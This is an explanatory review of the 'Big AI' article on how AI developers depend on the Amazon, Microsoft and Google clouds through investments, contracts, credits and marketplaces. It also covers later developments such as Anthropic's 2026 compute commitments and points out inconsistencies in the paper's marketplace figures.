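# "Big AI" by van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari: how AI depends on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds

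## What the article argues and what "Big AI" means

"Big AI" is a term from media studies for the convergence of artificial intelligence with the infrastructure, resources and investments of the largest technology companies. In *Big AI*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) apply the term to Amazon, Microsoft and Google (owned by Alphabet). They argue that companies that build or use AI come to depend on these three firms' computers and software, and often on their money as well. In their view, AI has developed more as part of the cloud business than as a separate industry.

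### What a cloud platform sells

A cloud platform rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. A company that needs a server can open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, start a "virtual machine" in one of the provider's data centres and pay for the hours it runs. The three companies also sell databases, security tools, programming tools and ready-made AI services such as Amazon's Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Customers give up some control in exchange. Van der Vlist and colleagues note that an AWS outage on June 13, 2023, disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit.

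Large AI models need an unusual amount of this kind of computing. To train one, a developer runs a vast amount of text or images through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months. The finished model needs more computation for every answer, so the bill rises with the number of users. The work also depends on data-centre sites and a small pool of engineers, which favours firms already operating at large scale, according to Kak and Myers West (2023) in *2023 Landscape*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They note that even Microsoft was rationing servers among its own AI teams to keep enough capacity for GPT-4, a model from its partner OpenAI. The institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) traces the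 pursuit of scale to around 2012, when it became apparent that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply most of the rented computing. For 2023, van der Vlist and colleagues put AWS at 32% of the market, Azure at 22% and Google Cloud at 11%, which matches the second-quarter estimates in Synergy Research Group's *Quarterly Cloud Market Once Again Grows by $10 Billion from 2022* (2023). They describe the AWS figure as the share of all cloud services that run on AWS, but Synergy, a market research firm, measures spending. Haranas (2026) reports Synergy's latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

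| | Q2 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| The three together | 65% | 63% | 61% |

The steady decline in the bottom row may not be real, because Synergy Research Group seems to have revised its numbers or definitions. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the combined share in the third quarter of 2023 at 61%, four points below the figure it had published for the previous quarter. In the newer series, the three companies' share went from 61% to 63% over two years and then back to 61%. Meanwhile, the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter, so their combined revenue rose from roughly $41 billion to roughly $102 billion. The clearest change is among the three, with Amazon losing share and Google gaining it.

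Haranas also lists newcomers, giving 3% to SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in 2026, and 2% each to CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's inclusion is surprising because it was a typical cloud customer in 2023. It does not prove that Anthropic has become independent, since a company can sell computing services from data centres it rents. Cloud shares are also a rough proxy for control over AI, because Google can train its own models on its own machines without raising any customer's cloud spending.

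### The authors and their questions

Fernando van der Vlist is an assistant professor in critical data and AI at the University of Amsterdam. Anne Helmond is an associate professor of media, data and society at Utrecht University, where Fabian Ferrari is an assistant professor in cultural AI.

Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari first presented the idea in October 2023, at the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Philadelphia, and published the full article in March 2024. Van der Vlist and Helmond developed it further on a panel in Sheffield that autumn. Van der Vlist now leads a project on "AI Power" that the Dutch Research Council is funding from 2025 to 2029.

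Their field, platform studies, deals with technical systems that outsiders build on, such as Facebook or the iPhone with its App Store. Its scholars ask how a system's owner persuades others to extend it, what rules the owner sets for them, and how dependent they become. Earlier work found that platform owners expand by buying other companies, signing partnerships, and publishing tools that let outside software connect to their own. Helmond's term "platformization" refers to the spread of this pattern across the web, mobile apps and whole industries. In *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*, from the Sheffield panel, van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to AI and used "convening power" to mean an owner's ability to gather outside developers and businesses around its own plans.

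This background explains much about the article. Van der Vlist and colleagues begin with public documents, surveying the three companies' deals and then mapping their cloud products and marketplaces. An economist studying the same industry would probably have begun with prices or the cost to customers of changing suppliers.

Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari pose two research questions: how scholars can theorise and investigate Big Tech's role in the industrialisation of AI, and what large-scale reliance on cloud infrastructure implies. They draw largely on earlier literature for the existence and strength of that reliance, and set out to describe the form it takes. Their evidence is therefore better suited to showing how AI and the clouds connect than to measuring how hard it would be to separate them.

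### Industrialisation and the AI stack

The authors use "industrialisation of AI" to mean the move of AI from research and development into commercial products and services across many industries. Much of this is undramatic, such as a bank screening payments with a rented fraud-detection service, and the authors write of AI "becoming mundane". They also claim that the move creates new dependencies on cloud infrastructure. This empirical claim is separate from the definition, since a hospital that runs a small diagnostic model on its own server has also moved AI out of the laboratory without using a cloud.

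The authors divide what an AI product needs into three layers, which together form the "AI stack". Infrastructure is the chips, the data centres and the cloud software that manages them. Models run on the infrastructure, and applications use the models. Outside developers and businesses whose own products rely on the stack form an ecosystem around it.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, as offered in early 2023, shows how the layers fit together. The model ran on Azure, OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft sold access to it through Azure OpenAI Service, so a programmer could send text to GPT-3 and get a response without owning the model or the machines. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to build OpenAI's models into its own applications. One of these was GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code. An outside company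 such as an insurer could find the Azure service in Microsoft's online store, the Azure Marketplace, and use it to build its own tool for handling claims.

OpenAI made the model, but Microsoft had something to sell at every layer. It also stood to earn from the insurer's tool whether or not Copilot succeeded. In *Mapping the landscape of cloud AI*, a summary for the journal's blog, van der Vlist and Helmond (2024) call this a dual form of power, in which the cloud companies own the infrastructure and also control marketplaces through which others distribute AI. GPT-3 is an unusually clear case, however, because other AI companies had looser arrangements, often with a "preferred" cloud provider rather than an exclusive one.

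### Why the industry concentrates

Van der Vlist and colleagues use as their framework three drivers of concentration in the AI sector that earlier research identified. They do not test the drivers separately.

One is the combination of proprietary hardware with proprietary software. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and offers them alongside Vertex AI, its software for building and running models. A developer who has built a product closely around both has to redo some of that work to move it elsewhere. The cloud companies, in turn, depend on Nvidia. The authors put its share of the global market for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, at over 80%, and present Google's and Amazon's in-house chips as a response.

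Expansion into other industries is another driver. The large technology companies promote easy-to-use AI tools as a "democratisation" of the technology. Developers who take up these tools, in a retail chain for instance, build more products on the provider's infrastructure and so strengthen its position, perhaps without realising it. But a growing market can also attract new suppliers, so expansion concentrates the industry only if most new users end up on the same few clouds.

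The authors also point to value chains, the sequences of companies between raw computing power and a finished product. One company may train a general-purpose model, another may adapt it to medical records, and a software firm may sell the result to hospitals. Each relies on the companies before it. The authors call Big Tech's part in these chains "facilitation", a milder word than control. But a cloud company that supplies the computing at the start of a chain and runs the store at the end is well placed to influence everyone in between.

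### How strong is the claim?

The literature contains at least three versions of the dependence thesis, and different evidence would count against each.

The most sweeping claim comes from Kak and Myers West, who wrote in April 2023 that "There is no AI without Big Tech." They argued that the largest companies have the most data about people's behaviour, that they have the computing power, and that governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets in a race with China, which brings political support. They called AI startups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because startups rent its servers and compete to be bought by it.

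Read literally, the slogan is false, because people routinely train useful models on their own computers. Kak and Myers West evidently had large models in mind. Writing with Meredith Whittaker in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2023, they limited the claim to "the current paradigm" of ever-larger systems and allowed for a very few exceptions. The Nation's *Silicon Landlords* quotes the passage. A leading large model whose makers needed neither Big Tech's computers nor its money would count against this narrower claim.

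DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose efficient models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is the obvious candidate. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) replies that work at the frontier still takes enormous computing power, and that DeepSeek is widely believed to have "distilled" its model from OpenAI's o1, meaning it trained the model on o1's outputs. If so, DeepSeek depended on Big Tech indirectly. The institute also argues that cheaper AI increases the use of AI, which brings the clouds more business. That may well be right, but a cloud company can profit from a model that someone else could have built without it.

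Kak and Myers West use "Big Tech" to mean Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. A model that Facebook's parent company, Meta, trains in its own data centres therefore fits their slogan, but it is a counter-example to any claim that AI depends on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds in particular.

In the conference paper *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2023) define the term differently, reserving it for types and uses of AI that "simply would not be feasible or even possible" without Big Tech's infrastructure, partnerships or investments. As a definition this cannot be false, although the category might be small. But they also apply it to particular companies, stating that the products of OpenAI and of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, would not have been possible without such support.

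That is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so a list of deals cannot establish it. A startup may accept Microsoft's offer because it has no other, or because Microsoft's is the best of five. Evidence against the claim would be a serious rival offer of money and computing at the time, or a comparable company that reached similar results on its own. Specialists like CoreWeave are alternative suppliers in 2026, but their growth is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have found several years earlier.

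The 2024 article is more cautious. Van der Vlist and colleagues now define Big AI by "interdependence" and add that it is "not the only conceivable path" for AI. The AI Now Institute likewise says that the industry's path is not the only one available. The dependence runs both ways, because the cloud companies want attractive models to sell and rely on chipmakers and on leases for data-centre sites.

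This version is the easiest to defend, partly because so little evidence could refute it. Almost any commercial deal makes two companies interdependent to some degree. Interdependence shows that one side has power over the other only if it is asymmetric, with one side losing much more if the relationship ends. Evidence that AI companies move their work between clouds cheaply, or that cloud companies have to make large concessions to keep them, would count against such an asymmetry. Ferrari's more recent research on "digital leverage" addresses power more directly. The Weizenbaum Institute describes it as examining how actors gain power from positions in AI production that others must pass through or negotiate with.

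"Big AI" sometimes goes beyond the cautious version of its argument. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari write of "interdependence" in one sentence and "structural dependency" in the next, and they say their analysis further substantiates the critique by Kak and Myers West. Documents about deals and products can support the claim of interdependence, since they record who is connected to whom and on what public terms. The stronger claims would need evidence about alternatives and the cost of switching.

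## How investments, partnerships and cloud credits tie AI companies to the clouds

The first half of the study surveys the deals that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have made with AI companies. Van der Vlist and colleagues used company blogs, press releases, startup-programme pages and two commercial databases of business deals, Crunchbase and Tracxn.

A cloud company gives an AI company money, computing time or both. The AI company builds its model on that cloud and spends part of the money on the provider's computing. Its engineers fit their code to the provider's tools and sometimes to its chips. The cloud company then sells access to the finished model, so the AI company also comes to rely on it for customers. Switching clouds would mean rewriting software, renegotiating contracts and perhaps losing sales.

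### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI went through each of these steps. It made Azure its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI, which Microsoft said in 2020 was among the five most powerful publicly known. Van der Vlist and colleagues put Microsoft's investment at $11 billion. The investment had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. OpenAI in turn committed to spend "billions" on Azure. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through Azure and built them into its office software, Edge browser and Bing search engine.

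When a startup spends a cloud company's investment on that company's own services, the FTC's staff call it "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a startup, which spends $800 million of it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company paid $1 billion for its stake, but its real outlay is $200 million plus the cost of running the servers. The startup gets computing it might not otherwise have afforded.

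This arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its AI partner ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. An ordinary venture capital fund has no such fallback, which may help explain why cloud companies were willing to invest so much.

At least one of the cloud companies has said publicly that separate teams handle investments and cloud contracts. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company's list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment.

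### What the contracts contain

The FTC, which could demand internal documents, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic in January 2024 to provide information on three partnerships. By the time of the report, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud and at least $4 billion on Amazon's, not counting any commitment attached to the second half of Amazon's investment. Google was therefore due to receive more in cloud fees than it had invested, although it also had to supply the computing.

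The documents describe ties that a press release would not reveal:

- The cloud companies held equity and rights to a share of revenue, in some cases including revenue from models that the AI company sold directly.
- At least one contract required "parity", meaning that the AI company could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers.
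- More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to the AI company's core technology. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to building advanced models of its own.
- The cloud companies could see financial data and future computing needs of firms with which they also competed.

Parity is probably the most important of these for the article's argument. An AI company might hope to stop depending on its cloud partner by building up its own direct sales. The easiest way to do that is to offer customers something the cloud does not have, which a parity clause prevents.

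In return for these concessions, the AI companies got discounts on computing, some much larger than certain advertised ones. The staff could not say how these compared with the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately. The report is also limited as evidence because it omits confidential details, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership has a term but not which one. It covers only the three largest partnerships and makes no finding that anyone broke the law.

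### Google's and Amazon's partners

The other partnerships in the article are looser. Anthropic and Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, named Google their preferred cloud provider and trained models on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google also listed Cohere's models in its marketplace. Stability AI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, chose Amazon as their preferred cloud provider and used SageMaker, Amazon's software for building and training models. The article reports no Amazon investment in either company, so these ties began with their use of Amazon's computing services.

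The same survey lists Anthropic as a Google partner, while Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies. The Israeli company AI21 Labs was in the same position. In 2023, two of the three cloud companies were competing to host or sell each company's models, which suggests that both had more bargaining power than the OpenAI case implies. Van der Vlist and colleagues list these overlaps but do not discuss them.

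They also include deals with established companies. Google and the business-software firm Salesforce, for example, linked their data services so that customers could work in Salesforce with models trained on Google's cloud. Dependence is harder to see here because Salesforce is a large company with its own customers.

### Credits and courses

Most startups will never negotiate a billion-dollar contract and usually start using a cloud through a startup programme. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run one. The main benefit is cloud credits, free or prepaid computing time that a startup can use only on the provider's cloud. The programmes also offer technical advice, training and introductions to investors or customers.

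Amazon gives startups $1 billion in credits a year on condition that they build on AWS, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Kim and Widder (2025) point out in *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments* that Amazon offers generative AI startups up to $300,000 each, three times what it offers other startups. They add that some of Google's programmes require startups to use Google Cloud and take an "AI-first" approach. Conditions like these could push a young company towards a product that needs a lot of computing, whether or not its customers need one.

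When the credits run out, the startup has working software on one cloud and has to start paying. The argument that this locks startups in is plausible, but "Big AI" gives no figures for how many stay, leave or fail at that point. The alternative to one cloud is usually another cloud. The FTC's staff cite a survey by Engine, a startup advocacy group, in which no startup ran its own hosting infrastructure. Credits may therefore affect which cloud a startup depends on more than whether it depends on one.

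Training courses influence individuals rather than companies. Amazon offers certificates for AWS developers and a miniature self-driving car, DeepRacer, for teaching machine learning. Engineers who have learned one provider's tools tend to choose them again at their next job. The article cites earlier research by Burkhardt and by Luchs and colleagues, who see such courses as a way to recruit users and make a provider's tools the standard. Free courses also teach general skills, and neither the article nor its sources separate this effect from the courses' effect on which tools people choose.

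### How many investments?

The article's totals for investments and acquisitions are its most quotable numbers but its weakest evidence. It doesn't say whether they count only AI deals, so they show that the three companies buy a great deal, but not how much of it is AI. Microsoft's $188 billion of acquisitions includes $19.7 billion for Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company. That is the largest AI purchase the article names, and it makes up about a tenth of the total. Amazon's $36.9 billion probably includes the grocery chain Whole Foods, which it bought for $13.7 billion in 2017.

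CSET used PitchBook, another commercial database, and filtered for AI companies using PitchBook's industry categories and keywords in company descriptions. Kim and Widder used Crunchbase to study investments in all kinds of startups.

| | Microsoft | Google (Alphabet) | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, all sectors (van der Vlist and colleagues) | 211 | 238 | 132 |
| Acquisitions, all sectors (same source) | 214 | 260 | 99 |
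| Spending on acquisitions (same source) | $188 billion | $41.8 billion | $36.9 billion |
| AI investments, 2011–2024 (CSET) | 511 | about 1,100 | 220 |
| Share of all investments made through accelerators (Kim and Widder) | 59.7% | 52.9% | 25.6% |

CSET counts far more AI deals than the article counts investments in every sector. The main reason is probably that CSET counts each company in an accelerator as an investment, and these make up 42% of the deals it found. Accelerators are programmes that support groups of very young companies, often with credits. Google for Startups alone has supported nearly 2,600 companies. CSET also includes acquisitions and covers at least one more year. The article may have counted only deals that the databases list under the parent company's name, leaving out startup programmes and venture funds.

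Which company ranks first depends on the measure. Van der Vlist and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, say that Microsoft leads in AI investment, but by CSET's count Alphabet has made about twice as many AI deals as Microsoft. Both could be right, because Microsoft's stake in OpenAI cost billions but counts as only a handful of deals.

Kim and Widder found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were each the only investor in 53 to 57% of the deals they joined, compared with an average of 34% for Apple, Meta, Tesla and Nvidia. They take this as a sign of heavy financial dependence. Accelerators, which normally have a single sponsor, may explain some of these deals, but they can't fully explain Amazon's figure, because Amazon made only about a quarter of its investments through them. A startup with only one investor in a deal may also have raised money from other funds in an earlier or later round.

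The trend toward deals with AI companies is clearer than the totals. By CSET's count, AI companies made up 25% to 30% of each firm's deals over the whole period, but about half of Microsoft's and Amazon's since 2023.

### The clouds' own suppliers

Microsoft and Google both worked with Nvidia to build AI supercomputers, another sign that the cloud companies depend on the chipmaker. Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. CUDA had four million developers in 2023, so rival chipmakers have to compete with Nvidia's hardware and also win over developers who are used to CUDA and have existing code written for it.

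The clouds' in-house alternatives include Google's TPUs and two Amazon chips, Trainium for training models and Inferentia for running them once trained. Partnerships with AI companies help the clouds develop such chips, because a chip designer needs a demanding customer. The FTC's staff found plans for cloud companies and their AI partners to jointly develop the cloud companies' chips to suit the partners' models.

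Code written for Nvidia chips is fairly portable because many clouds rent them out. Code tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips is tied much more closely to Amazon. A cloud company can therefore reduce its reliance on Nvidia by moving customers onto its own chips, but this makes those customers more dependent on its cloud unless they can write code for several kinds of chip.

### OpenAI and Anthropic after 2023

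"Big AI" describes Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud, but that arrangement ended in January 2025, when Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over new computing capacity. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Microsoft had given up this right, that it held about 27% of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS a few days later.

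"Big AI" also says that Amazon "does not directly invest in many AI startups". Amazon is still well behind by number of deals, but its stake in Anthropic has become one of the most valuable investments in the industry. Amazon valued that stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the financial filings of Anthropic and its partners.

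Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public is the most detailed account so far of what an AI company owes its suppliers. The company runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and rents capacity from SpaceX. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum payments from the November 2 amendment, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains the terms for leaving.

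| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
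| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | From early 2027, on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic must pay the three clouds minimums totaling $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all own shares in Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of stock under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, subject partly to revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, which it releases in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. These deals closely match the pattern in the 2024 article but are far larger. The shares carry no votes, so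 any influence Amazon and Google have probably comes through supply and funding terms. The contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon holds anything above its cap as interest-free loans, so the cap limits its share count more than its financial interest.

### Less dependence, or the same dependence spread out?

There is a good case that Anthropic is less dependent on the clouds than OpenAI was in 2023. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), it has spent years building software that assigns work to four families of chips (Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's) across different clouds. This lowers its costs and makes it harder for any one supplier to exploit its dependence. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds are also only 31% of the $895.4 billion it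 has committed to computing and infrastructure. That share somewhat understates Google's part, because the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity, some of it from Google.

Anthropic also needs the cloud companies' money less than it did. It sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion, which is well over twice the combined amount that Google and Amazon had promised but not yet invested.

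However, the ability to move work between clouds helps a company less if it has to pay all of them anyway. If Google raises its prices or provides poor service, Anthropic can shift work to Amazon, but it still owes Google the minimum until 2033. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers, which are also its competitors, could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from its orders.

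The figures also suggest that Anthropic depends on the cloud companies more than they depend on it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. The minimum it has agreed to pay each cloud company per year equals about 4% of revenue for Alphabet, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, by Cape Fear Advisors' calculation. If a contract collapsed, Anthropic would have far more trouble replacing the capacity than the cloud company would have replacing the income. Amazon is a partial exception because its stake in Anthropic is worth more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has agreed to pay it, which gives Amazon a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic healthy.

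SpaceX is the hardest supplier to fit into the article's account. Anthropic expects to reach full capacity in December 2026 and will then pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year. That is slightly more than the three clouds' combined minimums, which average roughly $34 billion a year. A company outside the three can evidently supply an AI developer on this scale. But SpaceX owns a competing AI developer, its capacity runs on Nvidia chips, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

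In the longer term, Anthropic plans to lease computing capacity in data centres that outside partners set up and manage for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. The programme would reduce the share of Anthropic's computing that comes from rivals, but it makes Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, a new creditor. Contracts attached to the filing show that Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion of financing to cover the rent, at 9% compound interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

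On this evidence, Anthropic depends less on any one cloud than OpenAI did in 2023, and less on the three clouds as a group than the article would suggest. It still depends on a few very large companies for computing, and most of them compete with it, own part of it or lend to it.

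## What the map of 852 cloud products and three marketplaces shows

The first half of the study covers the deals that a few AI companies have signed. For the second half, van der Vlist and colleagues mapped the products that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell to everyone, to see how AI fits in with the rest of the cloud. They then counted what other companies sell through the three clouds' online stores.

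### How the authors built the map

Their method, technography, involves studying a technical system by closely reading the public documents about it. For a cloud platform, these are mainly product pages and developer manuals. The researchers consider the manuals more reliable than advertising because programmers work from them, so mistakes would cause practical problems. Relying on the companies' documents also means the researchers don't have to define AI themselves. In their 2023 conference paper, van der Vlist and colleagues proposed "following" the companies to learn how these companies understand AI.

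The work had six steps:

1. In January 2023, the authors used web scrapers, programs that download pages automatically, to collect every product page listed in the three companies' directories.
2. They sorted the products into categories by hand, starting from the companies' own categories.
3. They searched each page for the names of other products, ignoring menus, headers and footers. Where one product's page mentioned another product, they drew a line between the two. The result is a citation network.
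4. They counted AI terms on each page, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning".
5. They repeated the search for product names on pages written for particular industries, such as healthcare and retail.
6. On June 30, 2023, they counted the listings in the three marketplaces.

Google's Vertex AI software illustrates the third step. Its documentation explains how to bring in data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and how to cut training costs with a product called AI Infrastructure. Each product named adds a line to the network, and repeated mentions make that line thicker. Products with more mentions appear larger in the diagrams.

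The article's dataset, *Cloud AI ecosystems of Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* (2023), covers 852 products. It contains 4,124 mentions of one product on another product's page, about five per product, and 318 mentions of products on industry pages.

### Where AI appears

| Category | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application development and integration | 273 | AWS Elastic Beanstalk, which runs customers' applications |
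| Computing and infrastructure | 240 | Azure Virtual Machines |
| Data and analytics | 115 | Amazon SageMaker, for building and training models |
| Security and compliance | 88 | AWS Identity and Access Management |
| Industry-specific solutions | 82 | Google's Cloud Healthcare API, for managing health data |
| Other | 54 | AWS Ground Station, for communicating with satellites |

Of the 115 data and analytics products, 86 belong to a subcategory for AI and machine learning, which is about a tenth of all 852 products. AI terms appear more widely, on the pages of 49.2% of Google's products, 36.8% of Azure's and 9% of AWS's. Van der Vlist and colleagues conclude that AI has become a component of the whole cloud rather than a separate line of products. For example, a retailer that buys BigQuery to store its sales figures also gets BigQuery ML, a tool for training models on them.

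AI products are also at the centre of two of the three networks. Google's central cluster contains Vertex AI, AI Infrastructure, BigQuery and Cloud Storage. Azure's network is centred on Machine Learning, Cognitive Services, Applied AI Services and Azure OpenAI. In AWS's central cluster, AI terms are common on SageMaker's pages and on those for consulting, training courses and ready-made solutions.

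The evidence that AI is a component of the whole cloud is reasonably good for Google and Azure but weak for AWS. AWS's 9% is slightly below the share of products in the AI subcategory across all three clouds, so AWS's pages may rarely mention AI outside the products that Amazon already labels as AI.

Product names and the choice of sources may each explain part of Amazon's lower percentages, so the figures don't establish that its cloud uses less AI. Microsoft and Google put AI terms in many of their product names, while Amazon uses names like SageMaker, Rekognition and Comprehend. A page about storage that recommends SageMaker may not contain the term "AI", as one that recommends Vertex AI would. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari also began with Amazon's technical documentation but with Microsoft's and Google's product catalogues, where promotional language is more likely. They say that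 they did not aim to compare the platforms directly.

A line in the network shows that a company presents two products as related, but the line is the same whether one is an essential component of the other or an optional extra. Each network also covers only one cloud, so it leaves out links to rival clouds and outside software. Those links might be signs that a customer could leave.

The dataset, *Cloud AI ecosystems of Amazon, Microsoft, and Google*, includes a comparison of Google's services with similar ones from Amazon and Microsoft. Customers could in principle switch clouds where close equivalents exist, but the article does not use the comparison to estimate how much work a move would take.

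### Products for particular industries

All three companies sell specialised products to other industries. In healthcare, Google offers a Medical Imaging Suite, Microsoft a Health Bot for building virtual assistants, and Amazon a service called HealthLake for processing medical and insurance data. Using the 318 mentions on industry pages, the authors identify four clusters of industries:

- healthcare and life sciences, with government and the public sector
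- financial services, consumer packaged goods, and supply chain and logistics
- media and entertainment, with gaming
- manufacturing, automotive, education, retail and telecommunications

Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari interpret the clusters as groups of industries with common needs. This is plausible for media and gaming, which both handle a lot of video and graphics, but less so for car makers and schools. The evidence is also limited, since 318 mentions across 12 industries and three clouds average about nine per industry on each cloud.

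Product names can also be misleading. The article lists AWS Health as one of Amazon's healthcare products, but the service alerts customers to outages and maintenance affecting their AWS systems. One such error makes little difference in a set of 852 products, though it could make more in a set of 318 mentions.

### The marketplaces

The product mentioned most often on the industry pages was AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store where customers can buy applications, trained models and consulting services from thousands of outside vendors. One listing, Fusus's Real-Time Crime Center, adds AI to the video feeds of police and emergency services.

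In the conference paper, van der Vlist and colleagues compare the cloud companies' control of their marketplaces to Amazon's power over the small businesses that sell through its shopping site.

Van der Vlist and colleagues counted the listings in each marketplace and searched for those that involved AI. They report AI shares of 10.2% for AWS, 6.1% for Azure and 7.6% for Google. The AWS and Azure shares match the totals printed in the article only if those two totals are swapped.

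| | AI results | Total as printed | AI share | Total if swapped | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 4,080 | 32,987 | 12.4% | 39,857 | 10.2% |
| Azure | 2,024 | 39,857 | 5.1% | 32,987 | 6.1% |
| Google | 483 | 6,387 | 7.6% | 6,387 | 7.6% |

The simplest explanation is that the text swaps the two totals. The authors could also have divided by the wrong totals, in which case the printed percentages are wrong.

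AWS's category counts add up to 85,230, more than twice either possible total, so many listings must be counted more than once. Its AI and machine learning category has 7,051 listings, far more than the 4,080 results of the AI search. Some vendors in that category may describe what a product does without using an AI term, or the category count may include duplicates.

The article's three totals also conflict with the dataset description. They add up to 79,231 listings, but *Cloud AI ecosystems of Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* gives 13,793 apps in all. The authors may have removed duplicates to reach the smaller number, but neither source explains the difference. Microsoft's *What is Azure Marketplace?*, an undated page, advertises "more than 15,000 apps and services" for Azure alone. That is more than the dataset has for all three stores, but less than half of either possible Azure total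 in the article.

Because of these discrepancies, it is unclear from the article whether AWS or Azure had the larger store, or what share of the listings involved AI. The 6,587 AI results would be 8% of the listings if the total is 79,231, but nearly half if it is 13,793. It is safer to say that Google's store was by far the smallest, since swapping the other two totals doesn't change that, and that the search returned about twice as many AI results for AWS as for Azure. The discrepancies don't affect the map of 852 products, which uses separate data.

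Since 2023, Microsoft has merged Azure Marketplace with AppSource, its other store (Microsoft, 2025), so its current numbers are not comparable with the article's. The merged store has over 3,000 AI products, according to RCP's *Microsoft Unifies Marketplaces, Adds AI Apps and Agents Category* (2025).

In 2025, Amazon added a category to its marketplace for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An Amazon executive said in July 2026 that the company had expected 50 partners at launch and got 900, and that the number had since passed 3,400, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds AI-assisted product listing service to its Marketplace portfolio* (2026), part of a series that Amazon sponsors. In December, Albertson (2026), in *Software growth*, gave the same figure as a number of listings, so it is unclear whether it refers to companies or products.

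Amazon's store is also becoming less tied to its cloud. Since late November 2026, US customers have been able to buy some of the store's software with an email address and a credit card, without an AWS account (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*). Companies can also give an AI agent a budget and rules for choosing software (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). If agents come to do much of the buying and search only one store, its owner's decisions about which products to list and how to rank them will matter more.

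### Limits of the method

Public documentation shows what a company offers and how it presents its products, but not how many customers use them or whether those customers could leave. A service with few customers can look as important on the map as one that thousands of businesses rely on, if other pages mention it often enough.

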